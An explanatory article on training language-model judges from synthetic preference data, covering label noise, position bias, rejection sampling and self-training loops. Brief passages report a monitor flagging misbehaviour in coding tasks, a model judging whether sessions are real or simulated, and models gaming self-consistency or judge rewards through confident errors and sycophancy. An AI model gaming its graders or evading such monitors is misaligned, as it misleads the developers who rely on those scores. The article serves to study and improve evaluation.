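# Training language models as automatic evaluators from synthetic preference data, and the risks of using them as graders

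## What an automatic evaluator does and why developers train one

A language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that writes text in reply to an instruction. An automatic evaluator, also called a judge or autorater, is a language model that grades another language model's writing. Developers use judges because many of the tasks they give models have no single correct answer. A few lines of code can check whether the answer to a sum is 280, but not whether a travel blog post is engaging, so for years people did that kind of grading by hand.

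Some automatic evaluators are general-purpose models prompted to grade. Others are trained to grade, often on synthetic preference data. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same instruction and a label marking the better one. In synthetic data, a model or program produces both the responses and the label, without a human rater.

### One judgment from start to finish

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a short example. A user poses a school math problem, asking for the total cost of five science fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. Response A gives $115 and response B gives $295.

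The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4, which received the question, both responses and instructions to act as an impartial judge. The instructions were to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order of the responses, their length and the assistants' names. GPT-4 had to explain its judgment first and then give its verdict as one of three letters, for A, B or a tie, in a fixed format that a program could extract.

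When GPT-4 judged two responses to a math problem, it declared response B correct before doing the arithmetic. It then added $100 for the novels, $90 for the history books and $90 for the philosophy books, got $295, and chose B. The correct total is $280, so both responses were wrong. GPT-4 got $280 when the researchers gave it the problem without the responses, and they concluded that the responses had misled it. The text a judge writes before its verdict is its reasoning trace, and here the trace at least lets a reader find the addition error.

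Often the difference between the two responses is less clear. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta's AI research lab, shows a judge comparing two answers to a question about the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers reach 35% by the same formula in nearly the same words. The judge set five criteria, gave both answers full marks on four, and chose A by one point on the fifth because "percentage difference" was the more specific term. It is hard to tell from the judge's written reasoning whether this was a real preference or an arbitrary choice with reasons added.

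### Comparing two responses or scoring one

Both examples use pairwise judging, where the judge picks the better of two responses. In pointwise judging, it scores a single response, for instance from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ranking six models takes 15 comparisons per question and ranking a hundred takes 4,950, while pointwise judging needs one score per model. They also note that single scores can miss small differences and are likely to shift more when a developer changes the judge. GPT-4 picked the same winner in both formats 97% of the time on first-turn questions where neither format produced a tie.

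Either format can include a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten math questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of responses in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. The number of errors fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included a solution GPT-4 had written earlier without seeing the responses. The gap is large, although 20 judgments is a small sample.

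More recent pointwise judging tends to use a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), the judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met. Weights can be negative. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for advice on when to see a doctor, and −2 for padding. A padded response with the correct dose but no advice would score 5 − 2 = 3.

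### Position-consistent accuracy

A judge's choice between two responses can depend on which comes first. To measure this, a tester runs the judge on every pair twice, once in each order. Position-consistent accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge gets right both times.

Position-consistent accuracy, which counts a pair only if the judge is right in both orders, can be far lower than ordinary accuracy. A judge might be right on 75% of pairs when the better response comes first and on 75% when it comes second. If it fails on the same pairs in both orders, its position-consistent accuracy is also 75%. If it fails on a different quarter of the pairs in each order, the figure drops to 50%. A judge with 75% ordinary accuracy can therefore score anywhere from 50% to 75% on the stricter measure. Random guessing scores 25% on average, and a judge that always picks the first response scores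 zero, although its ordinary accuracy averages 50%.

Wang and colleagues reported both measures for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the Meta model they started from, on pairs from HelpSteer2, a collection of responses with human ratings. The model was right on 65.2% of pairs in one order, 65.8% in the other, and 56.5% in both, so its verdict changed with the order on about 18% of pairs. Five rounds of training raised average accuracy from 65.5% to 71.0% and position-consistent accuracy from 56.5% to 60.6%. By the same calculation, the trained model's verdict still changed with the order on about 21% of pairs.

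Having the judge read each pair of responses twice, once in each order, still helps when the judge is in use and nobody knows the right answer. Zheng and colleagues did this with GPT-4, counting a win only if the same response won both times and a tie otherwise.

### Judges and reward models

A reward model also grades responses, but it outputs only a number. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing the part that produces words with a part that produces a score. They then train it to give the better response in each preference pair a higher score.

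A reward model costs less to run than a judge, which has to write out its reasons before each verdict, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged. Written reasons also do not guarantee better grading. RewardBench is a 2024 test set of preference pairs in chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model that Nvidia built from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the HelpSteer2 ratings scored 88.8 on it, while a judge that Wang and colleagues trained from a Llama 3 model of the same size, on the same ratings, scored 85.6. However, a judge provides an explanation that a person can check, and a developer can change its criteria by editing the prompt.

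Judges and reward models overlap in practice. If a developer converts a judge's verdict into a number and trains a model on it, the judge serves as a reward model.

### How training works, and where the grade comes in

Developers commonly use three methods to train both judges and the policy, which is the model whose outputs a judge grades.

- Supervised fine-tuning shows the model an input together with a finished output and adjusts the model so that this output becomes more probable. For a judge, the input is a pair of responses and the output is a reasoning trace with a verdict.
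- Preference optimization works from preference pairs. In its best-known form, direct preference optimization (DPO), training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as the baseline. It needs no separate reward model.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own responses. A grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the kinds of responses that earned high rewards more likely.

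*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and distillation (learning from other models' outputs) as the standard training approach. It attributes essentially all of the model's gains to better synthetic tasks and training environments, and none to new algorithms.

The reward is the hard part of reinforcement learning. In math and coding, a program can often compare an answer with a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that recent work on open-ended tasks has a judge assess each criterion of a rubric and combines the results into one number, so the training depends heavily on how good the judge is.

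### Where judges take over from people

Benchmark scoring is the most familiar use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied that model, describes model graders that check whether responses break OpenAI's content policies. Another grader, with web access, looks for factual errors in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. People who independently checked the same claims agreed with this grader 75% of the time. OpenAI staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had. That is a decent reason to trust the grader, although it rests on OpenAI's own reading of the disputed cases.

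Judges also filter and build training data. Wang and colleagues had a language model sort a large pool of real user instructions by category, then kept the 20,582 it classified as reasoning because they expected those to be difficult. A pairwise judge can also pick the better response in each of thousands of pairs, and the labeled pairs then become training data for DPO.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the clearest recent account of using judges as a source of reward. DeepSeek uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it used to rely on reward models that only output a score and required extensive human labelling. It has replaced them with a "generative reward model" that grades the policy's work using rubrics. The policy itself is the grader, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering together, with only a small set of human annotations.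 DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but the paper's description of the method doesn't include a measurement of the judge's accuracy.

To make GPT-5 less sycophantic, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. OpenAI did not specify whether a model or people did the scoring, but a model seems much more likely because reinforcement learning uses so many responses.

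The newest of these uses is monitoring what a model does as it carries out tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with the new model. A monitor, also a language model, labeled each result by type of misbehavior and by severity from 0 to 4. It flagged 34 of Astra's results at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI now runs similar monitoring on all outside use of Astra that involves tools.

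In the same exercise, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as a pairwise judge to test how realistic the replays were. OpenAI showed it a real work session beside a simulated one and asked which was real. It wrongly picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

### From AI feedback to trained judges

The idea of replacing human labels with a model's goes back at least to December 2022, when researchers at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback*. They gave a model a list of written principles, had it choose the less harmful of two responses, and used those choices instead of human labels on harmlessness.

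Half a year later, Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, with a prompt and no special training, could stand in for human graders more generally. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models, and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

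Those two figures did a lot to get model grading accepted, but they make it look somewhat more reliable than it is. When ties were included, and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers were counted as ties, agreement on the first questions was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement also rose from about 70% when the two models were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. When a developer compares this month's version of a model with last month's, the two are usually closely matched.

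Although prompting works well, developers still train judges because off-the-shelf models grade some tasks better than others. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 75.4 on RewardBench with only a prompt, and 85.6 after Wang and colleagues trained it on HelpSteer2, which holds about 10,000 human annotations. But training on human labels brings back the expense that automatic judges were supposed to remove. The labels are slow to collect, and hard coding or math problems require expert annotators. Labels also become outdated, because they cover responses from the models that existed at the time. As models improve, a judge trained on those labels has to grade responses unlike any in its training data.

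In October 2024, Meta released the Self-Taught Evaluator, a judge model that learns from preference pairs no human has labelled. Reuters' *Meta releases AI model that can check other AI models' work* presented it as a possible path to "less human involvement in the AI development process" and described human feedback as expensive and inefficient. The article also noted that Google and Anthropic had published research on AI feedback but tended not to release their models for public use. Jason Weston, one of the Meta researchers, told Reuters he hoped AI would get better at checking its own work until it was "better than the average human".

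People wrote the instructions in the training data, which came from a public collection of chatbot conversations, so Reuters slightly overstated the case when it also reported that the data were entirely AI-generated. The method also needs a starting model already reasonably aligned with human preferences, which Wang and colleagues listed as a limitation. In practice, this means a model shaped by earlier human feedback. The step Meta removed was the one where a person reads two responses and marks the better one.

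## How preference pairs are made without human raters

Without human raters, a developer can label which of two responses is better by writing one so that it should be worse, comparing both with a known answer, or having another model choose. The method affects how many labels are wrong and what a judge model can learn from them besides quality.

### Answering a slightly different question

The Self-Taught Evaluator was trained on pairs in which the worse response answers a different instruction. Wang and colleagues took real instructions from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, answer each one normally to produce the winning answer. In a second prompt, they gave Mixtral the instruction and the winning answer, and asked it to write a modified instruction that was "highly relevant but not semantically identical",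 along with a high-quality answer to the modified instruction that would be a poor answer to the original. This second answer became the losing one. Each training example contains the original instruction and the two answers in random order, but not the modified instruction.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. The model first answers normally, saying to blot the stain and dab it with cold water and a little mild detergent. It then changes the question to be about a cotton tablecloth and gives a good answer to that, which is to stretch the cloth over a bowl and pour boiling water through the stain. Boiling water would ruin wool, so this second answer becomes the rejected one when paired with the original question. Both answers are fluent and confident, so a judge has to work out which one suits a wool carpet.

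The label's usefulness depends on how much the model changes the question. If it had changed "wool carpet" to "wool rug", the second answer would be as good as the first and the label would be arbitrary. If it had asked which red wine goes with lamb, a judge could reject the second answer as off topic without knowing anything about stains. The prompt calls for a change between these extremes, but nothing measures whether the model made one.

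### Asking for a bad answer

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler method on the same instructions, asking the model for a bad answer to the original question. After one round of training, the judge scored 80.7 on RewardBench with this method and about 83.5 with modified instructions (the paper's text gives 83.8 and its tables 83.5).

A gap of about 3 points is probably not due to chance, because reshuffling the order of the responses moved the score of a later version of the judge by only 0.6 points. But the choice of model matters nearly as much as the choice of method. When Llama 3 instead of Mixtral wrote both the responses and the first judgments, the score fell from 83.9 to 81.4. The advantage of modified instructions might therefore be smaller or larger with another generator.

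Wang and colleagues don't explain the gap. One plausible reason is that a model told to write badly makes obvious mistakes, so the judge learns to spot deliberately bad answers, which it will rarely see in use. Answers to the wrong question aren't written badly on purpose, so they may be more like the weak answers the judge will have to grade.

### Problems with known answers

Math problems allow more reliable labels. The model answers each problem several times, a program compares the final answers with the known solution, and the developer pairs a right answer with a wrong one. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, made 4,141 pairs this way from the MATH dataset and added 17,588 of the Self-Taught Evaluator's modified-instruction pairs. *J1* (2025) used the same two methods to make its 22,000 pairs.

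The label depends only on the final answer, so a response that reaches the right number by a faulty argument is still labeled as the better one. The method also needs both a right and a wrong answer to the same problem. If a model has a 95% chance of solving each problem and its attempts are independent, four attempts give a usable pair for only 19% of problems, and twenty attempts for 64%.

In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 20 answers per problem, using 12 models from six families. They objected that the Self-Taught Evaluator and its successor used a single fixed generator, which limits the variety of responses a judge sees. That seems right. When generators are mixed, though, stronger models supply more of the right answers, so a judge could learn to recognize their style instead of checking the math.

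For tool calls, Xu and colleagues used a program to introduce errors into correct calls. A tool call is a structured request that a model sends to other software, such as a weather service. The program might remove a required argument, add an extra one, break the syntax, or put the word "three" where the service expects a number. The original call is then labeled as better than the broken one. This label is about as reliable as a synthetic label can be, because the program introduced the error itself.

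The error types that Xu and colleagues name cover a narrow range. Ordinary validation software can catch most of them, and none resembles a well-formed request with the wrong content, such as one for the weather in the wrong city. Their 8-billion-parameter judge reached 80.3% position-consistent accuracy on When2Call, a test of choosing the right tool, compared with 75.8% for GPT-5. However, its much larger training set also included preference pairs released with When2Call, so the result is weak evidence about injected errors in particular.

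### Letting an existing model choose

Most requests have no known answer and no syntax to break. Developers can still sample responses and have a model pick the better of two, but the model will often be wrong when they are close in quality. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson et al., 2024) avoided close pairs by sampling 64 responses from the policy, running a tournament among them with an existing preference model, and keeping only the best and the worst.

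The argument that the label should be correct assumes that the preference model's estimate of the probability that one response beats another is never off by more than ε.

1. Take a pair where the better response is certain to be better, so the true probability is 1. The model gives this pair at least 1 − ε.
2. The method keeps the pair with the highest estimate. With enough samples, that estimate is also at least 1 − ε.
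3. The true probability for the chosen pair can be at most ε lower than the estimate, so it is at least 1 − 2ε.

If ε is 0.1, at least 80% of the labels are right. But the assumption is strong because it must hold for every pair, including the oddest responses found by searching through many samples. The preference models in the experiments agreed with held-out human labels only 67% to 73% of the time.

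The experiments still support the idea. With only two samples per question, the model had to label every pair, and the extra data made the trained reward model worse. With 64 samples, the extra data raised accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points, compared with the gain of about 1 point that typically comes from doubling the human data. Pace and colleagues attribute part of this improvement to using responses from the policy itself, so that the reward model trains on the kind of text it will later grade. They worried that sampling more responses might produce some that fool the preference model, but saw no sign of this up to 64 samples.

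West-of-N starts from existing preferences, which came from people in the main experiments. The results were similar when model-labeled pairs replaced these human preferences. The method's other drawback is that it keeps the pairs with the widest gap in quality, while developers often need a judge for responses that are close in quality.

A more direct approach is to have a stronger model judge pairs of answers. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, collected answers from 11 open models to 105,000 tasks, picked two answers at random for each task, and had GPT-4 score both and give reasons. They set aside 5,000 tasks for testing. The 100,000 training judgments cost about $4,000, or four cents each.

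Labels generated by GPT-4 inherit its weaknesses. On the test tasks, about 14% of GPT-4's verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. GPT-4 also gave different scores and judgments on most tasks when given a reference answer. Zhu and colleagues checked and relabeled the test set themselves, but not the training set.

On PandaLM, a separate test set with human labels, the largest JudgeLM model matched the labels 75.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for its teacher, GPT-4, so it did not simply copy these errors. Training on many examples can average out a teacher's inconsistent mistakes, but not the ones it makes every time.

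Later projects tried to get cleaner labels from the labeling model. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) had GPT-4o judge each pair in both orders, and kept a judgment for fine-tuning only if GPT-4o picked the intended winner both times. Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes labeling pairs with known answers where they existed and a language-model judge elsewhere, then replacing the judge with a reward model. *RMBoost* warns that labels from language models can add noise that impedes training, and proposes choosing the label before writing the second response, which is closer to the earlier method of deliberately writing a worse response.

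### What different training pairs improve

Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 model separately on pairs from four sources and tested each version on RewardBench. The coding and reasoning pairs came from WildChat instructions. Each math pair combined a right and a wrong answer to a problem from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Only the safety pairs used human labels.

| Training pairs | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
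|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 75.4 |
| Safety | 97.2 | 55.4 | 87.0 | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Math | 96.1 | 58.8 | 79.4 | 83.0 | 79.3 |
| Coding | 96.6 | 55.9 | 85.3 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Reasoning | 97.5 | 70.6 | 84.2 | 81.6 | 83.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that each source mostly improves the related category. The safety pairs did give the best safety score, and the math pairs gave the best reasoning score. The coding pairs fit this conclusion less well, since they added 16 points on safety and only about 1 on reasoning. The math pairs also added 10 points on safety. A good part of the safety gain probably came from practice at judging, whatever the subject.

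Only the reasoning instructions raised the hard chat score, by almost 12 points. The coding instructions lowered it by 3 points, so the choice of instructions can matter as much as how a developer builds the pairs.

One round of training on HelpSteer2's human ratings gave an overall score about 2 points higher than one round on the synthetic reasoning pairs. Scores were equal on hard chat, but the human ratings gave higher scores on safety and reasoning. Mixing the two kinds of data in various proportions gave scores between 83.3 and 85.8, so adding synthetic pairs to human ones helped very little.

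### Where the labels go wrong

The clearest evidence of a bad label is a pair that Wang and colleagues print as a training example. Both answers to the percentage-difference question give 35%. The losing answer opens by calling this the "percentage increase from 12000 to 16200", so the modified instruction was probably to find the percentage increase. The two questions have the same answer, so nothing is wrong with the losing response. The judge's reasons for marking it down therefore look like justifications for a label that had no basis.

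One printed pair isn't enough to tell how common this is, and Wang and colleagues give no estimate. Their training loop discards a pair if none of 15 sampled judgments agrees with the label, but this catches few mistakes. If two answers are equally good and each judgment is an independent coin flip, the chance that all 15 go against the label is about 1 in 33,000. Even if the judge favors the supposed loser 80% of the time, at least one judgment will match the wrong label in 96% of cases, and the pair will stay in the data with a written argument for the wrong answer.

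The opposite problem is a losing response that is too easy to recognize. A judge can get such pairs right by learning a cue, such as being off topic, that doesn't help when both responses address the question. The evidence for this is indirect. It comes from the weaker result with deliberately bad answers and from the uneven progress of the Self-Taught Evaluator, which gained 13 points on RewardBench over five rounds but only about 1 point in agreement with human votes on MT-Bench, from 77.8% to 78.9%. MT-Bench left little room for improvement, though, because people often disagree with each other on it.

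The same judge also improved on HelpSteer2, which contains ordinary responses, not ones deliberately written to be off topic. This is evidence against the cue explanation, since the judge must have learned something about quality in general. It is still unclear how much of its RewardBench gain came from cues. One way to find out would be to compare it with a second judge trained on pairs whose rejected responses all stay on topic.

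Some developers try to make the worse answer in each pair harder to spot. *MR. Judge* (2025), which trains judges for questions about images, has a model write wrong answers with "subtle yet plausible errors". A subtler error makes a more useful training pair, but it also raises the chance that the answer isn't actually wrong.

### Counterfactual pairs with a separate check

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad et al., October 2026) describes a method aimed at both problems. It is meant to improve small judges that check a single response against one yes-or-no criterion, such as whether it contains a hallucination (a made-up claim). The usual training data for such judges consists of responses to many different questions, with each response marked pass or fail. These responses differ in topic, length and style as well as in whether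 they meet the criterion, so the labels don't show which difference matters.

The method starts with one labeled response to a question. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a second response to the same question, intended to get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two in both orders, and the pair is kept only if both verdicts match the intended labels. If they don't, DeepSeek-V3.2 tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The judge is trained on both single responses and pairs, but in use it grades one response at a time.

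The sizes of the training sets give a rare hint of how often synthetic labels fail. Of the 3,436 labeled responses across the six criteria, 3,142 were paired with an accepted response with the opposite label. For the other 9%, no attempt passed the check. This failure rate ranged from 1% for whether a text reads as AI-written to 15% for factual correctness. Some of these failures may be errors by the checking model. Still, a capable model with a clear criterion and several tries could not reliably produce a response with the opposite label. The Self-Taught Evaluator's generator had neither a fixed criterion nor a separate checker.

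Zangooei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, for each criterion. They measured macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights performance on passing and failing responses equally. The average was 74.5 before training, 87.9 after training on single responses, and 90.4 with the pairs added. Training on the pairs alone gave only 75.9. Learning which of two responses is better apparently doesn't teach a judge how good a response must be to pass.

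An earlier way to use both kinds of data is to train one model on single responses and another on pairs, then average their weights. This gave 86.6, worse than leaving the pairs out. Zangooei and colleagues explain the difference by how sharply each kind of error grows as a weight moves away from its best value. For a single weight, their result simplifies to:

θ_joint = (w·h_point·θ_point + (1 − w)·h_pair·θ_pair) / (w·h_point + (1 − w)·h_pair)

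Here θ_point and θ_pair are the best values of the weight for single responses and for pairs, w is the share of single responses in the training data, and each h measures how sharply the error grows as the weight moves away from its best value. If a weight hardly affects performance on pairs, h_pair is near zero and joint training leaves the weight near θ_point. Averaging still moves it toward θ_pair, which hurts performance on single responses for no benefit.

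The gain of 2.5 points is believable but not large. It was 4.7 points for hallucination and 0.9 for safety, and the safety gain was within the variation between test runs. The version with pairs also had nearly twice as many training examples, and each version was trained only once. None of the versions used unchecked pairs, so the experiment can't be used to measure how much the check contributed. The small judge also scored higher than Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, which scored 78.6, but Gemini was only prompted, while the small judge had trained on hundreds of labeled examples from the same datasets as the test.

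A correctly labeled pair can still contain a cue that gives away the answer. Zangooei and colleagues intend the two responses to differ only in whether they meet the criterion, with style and length held fixed. In the safety pair they print, the question is how to pickpocket a stranger. One response gives instructions, and the other begins "I cannot and will not provide instructions". The label is correct, but a judge could choose the safe response by learning that safe responses open with a refusal.

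## The self-taught training loop, step by step

The Self-Taught Evaluator, which Meta published in August 2024, trains a judge that writes its reasons before its verdict. A preference pair shows which of two responses is better but not why, so a language model writes the reasons. The model judges each pair many times, and a program keeps one judgment that reaches the labeled verdict. The next version of the judge trains on these judgments.

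### One round of the loop

Wang and colleagues ran five rounds of this loop. Their seed model, the model that the loop starts from, was Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

1. Mixtral sorts the WildChat instructions by category, and the researchers keep the 20,582 reasoning instructions.
2. Mixtral writes a good response to each instruction and a worse one that answers a modified instruction. A program puts the two in random order.
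3. The current judge reads each pair and writes 15 judgments, each with a reasoning trace and a verdict. The sampling is partly random, so the judgments differ.
4. A program discards every judgment whose verdict contradicts the label. It then keeps one of the others at random, or drops the pair if there are none. This is rejection sampling.
5. The program evens out the verdicts, so that "A is better" and "B is better" are equally common.
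6. The researchers fine-tune the seed model to produce the remaining judgments.
7. The fine-tuned model becomes the judge in step 3 of the next round.

Each round of fine-tuning starts from the original Llama model, so a judge influences the next one only through the judgments it wrote. Wang and colleagues expected the training set to grow each round because a better judge agrees with the label on more pairs.

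The first round is distillation, because Mixtral wrote both the responses and the judgments. Llama wrote the judgments from the second round on. The first round also brought the largest improvement, 8.5 of the 12.9 points that the judge gained on RewardBench over all five rounds. When Llama judged Mixtral's responses in the first round instead, the score was only 80.0. When Llama wrote both the responses and the judgments, the judge still gained 6 points in that round. Wang and colleagues report no later rounds for this version, so it is unclear whether it would have caught up.

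### Five rounds of results

The first five score columns below are from RewardBench. The MT-Bench column shows agreement with human voters, excluding ties, and the last column shows position-consistent accuracy on HelpSteer2.

| Round | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | MT-Bench | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 56.5 |
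| 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 | 78.7 | 58.8 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 | 78.9 | 61.1 |
| 4 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 61.9 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 60.6 |

This was a strong result for 2024. GPT-4 scored 84.3 on RewardBench with only a prompt, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 88.1. Saha and colleagues surpassed it in January 2025, reaching 93.9 with similar pairs and a different training method.

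Nearly all of the rise came from hard chat and safety. The reasoning score peaked at 83.9 in the third round and ended at 81.0, which is odd for a judge trained only on reasoning instructions. This may be because RewardBench's reasoning pairs are about math and code, while the main experiment left out coding instructions, which the sorting step had put in a separate category.

Taking the majority verdict of 32 judgments raised the final score by 0.4 points, to 88.7. (The paper's text gives this figure for the third round, but its table gives it for the fifth.) The gain took 32 times as much computation and is smaller than the change that reordering the responses can cause.

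Balancing the verdicts in training did not remove the effect of response order. The final judge scored 85.5 on RewardBench when the better response always came first and 91.1 when it always came second, so it leaned toward the second response.

The MT-Bench average stayed flat, but agreement with human voters changed within categories. It rose from 73.8% to 81.8% on coding questions and from 80.0% to 82.5% on math, but fell from 70.0% to 68.5% on writing and from 78.8% to 75.2% on role-play. The judge seems to have improved where answers are right or wrong and become slightly worse where the choice depends more on taste, although results for single categories vary from round to round.

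Saha and colleagues later compared Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, without judge training, with a version of the Self-Taught Evaluator that scores 90.0 on RewardBench. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style or small changes in content mislead a judge, the trained judge had 73.6% position-consistent accuracy and the untrained model 64.9%. On FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs in which only one response obeys all the instructions, the trained judge scored 46.8% and the untrained model 44.4%, a difference of about five pairs. On JudgeBench, which has hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, math and coding, the trained judge did slightly worse, at 48.3% against 50.3%.

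The comparison is rough, because Saha and colleagues don't specify which Llama model that version started from. Still, it is consistent with what rejection sampling can do, which is select among judgments the model can already write. The loop can make useful steps more common, such as checking a response against the question, but it doesn't add knowledge of chemistry or programming.

### Human labels in the same loop

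Wang and colleagues also ran the loop on HelpSteer2, using its human ratings as labels. The model's RewardBench score was 85.6 after the first round, 86.3 after the second, and 87.0 after the third and fourth. It scored higher than the model trained on synthetic pairs after the first round, but lower by the third.

The final judge trained on synthetic pairs did better on hard chat than the one trained on human labels (84.2 against 77.2) but worse on reasoning (81.0 against 85.1). The two were level on safety. Combining the two sources in sequence didn't help. When a judge already trained on HelpSteer2 wrote the judgments for the synthetic pairs, the score was 87.0 after one round and 86.6 after two.

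The 1.3-point gap between 88.3 and 87.0 is small, and the two datasets differ in their mix of instructions. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 reward model scored 88.8, slightly higher than both judges. The experiment is good evidence that synthetic labels can replace this set of human labels with little or no loss in RewardBench score, but much weaker evidence that synthetic labels are better in general.

### How wrong labels get through

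Rejection sampling removes few wrong labels, because one matching judgment out of 15 is enough to keep a pair. If each judgment agrees with the label with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of keeping the pair is:

P(keep) = 1 − (1 − p)^15

If each judgment has only a 10% chance of matching a wrong label, the chance that none of the 15 match is 0.9^15, or about 21%, so the pair stays in the data 79% of the time. With a 5% chance per judgment, it stays 54% of the time, and with a 1% chance, 14%.

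The effect on a whole dataset depends on how many labels are wrong to begin with. If 10% are wrong, and the judge agrees with a right label 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time, then with 15 judgments per pair, nearly all the correctly labeled pairs and 79% of the mislabeled ones remain. Wrong labels still make up about 8% of the training set. With one judgment per pair, they would make up only about 1%, but a tenth of the correctly labeled pairs would be lost.

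So extra samples weaken the filter, but Wang and colleagues used them because they keep more hard pairs in the training data. A judge that gets a difficult comparison right one time in ten will usually produce at least one correct judgment in 15, and that judgment is a valuable training example. But the filter can't distinguish a hard pair with a right label from an easy pair with a wrong one, because the judge rarely agrees with the label in either case. Keeping a pair only when most of the 15 judgments match the label would remove nearly all the wrong labels in this example, but it would also remove the pairs that are most useful for training.

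The damage from a wrong label also depends on whether the model ever produces the answer the label marks as correct. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong label inactive if the model never produces that answer and active if it sometimes does. An inactive label mostly wastes data, because there is no matching output to reinforce. Training on an active label makes the wrong answer more likely.

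They tested both kinds of wrong label by training a small Qwen model on 800 math problems with reinforcement learning. With 10% of labels wrong, the model averaged 44.5 on six math benchmarks when the wrong labels were inactive and 38.2 when they were active. With 90% wrong, it averaged 36.2 with inactive labels and 21.7 with active ones, which is below its score of 24.8 before training. A pairwise judge has only two possible verdicts and can produce either, so nearly all of its wrong labels are active. The analogy is imperfect, because writing a false justification differs from solving a math problem, but it suggests that judges get the more harmful kind of wrong label.

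More reassuring evidence comes from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), where models trained with up to 30% wrong labels mostly did about as well on tests as models trained on clean ones. But Llama's training reward on math stayed nearly the same however many labels were wrong, a worrying sign that it was fitting the wrong answers. Yang and colleagues also saw a model partly recover from wrong labels. With half the labels wrong, its most common answer was soon right on more than 60% of the training problems, apparently because what it learned from the good labels carried over to the rest.

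### Whether repeated rounds amplify errors

A judge trained to justify a wrong label will probably agree with similar labels more often in the next round, so more of those pairs will pass the filter and the error could grow. Two features of the Self-Taught Evaluator work against this. Each pair's label is fixed when the pair is constructed, so the judge never sets it. Training also restarts from the seed model every round, so errors can't build up in the model's weights.

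Many related methods lack the first of these protections. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes self-rewarding language models, which write several responses, score them, and train on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. If the model overrates long answers, its training data will favor them.

The clearest evidence of amplification comes from loops that reward a model for its own confidence or consistency. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a model for agreeing with itself across repeated attempts at math problems. The model quickly did about as well as models trained on the true answers. But it could also earn the reward by being consistently wrong, and they found that training could come to favor confident errors. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports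 the same pattern over longer runs. Training on the model's own certainty collapsed, and with majority voting, reward jumped and then performance dropped.

Judges can cause a similar problem. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) describes training a model to reason about images, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. When the judge's raw score was used as the reward, the model settled too early on whatever the judge preferred, so the method lets the judge adjust another reward only within fixed bounds.

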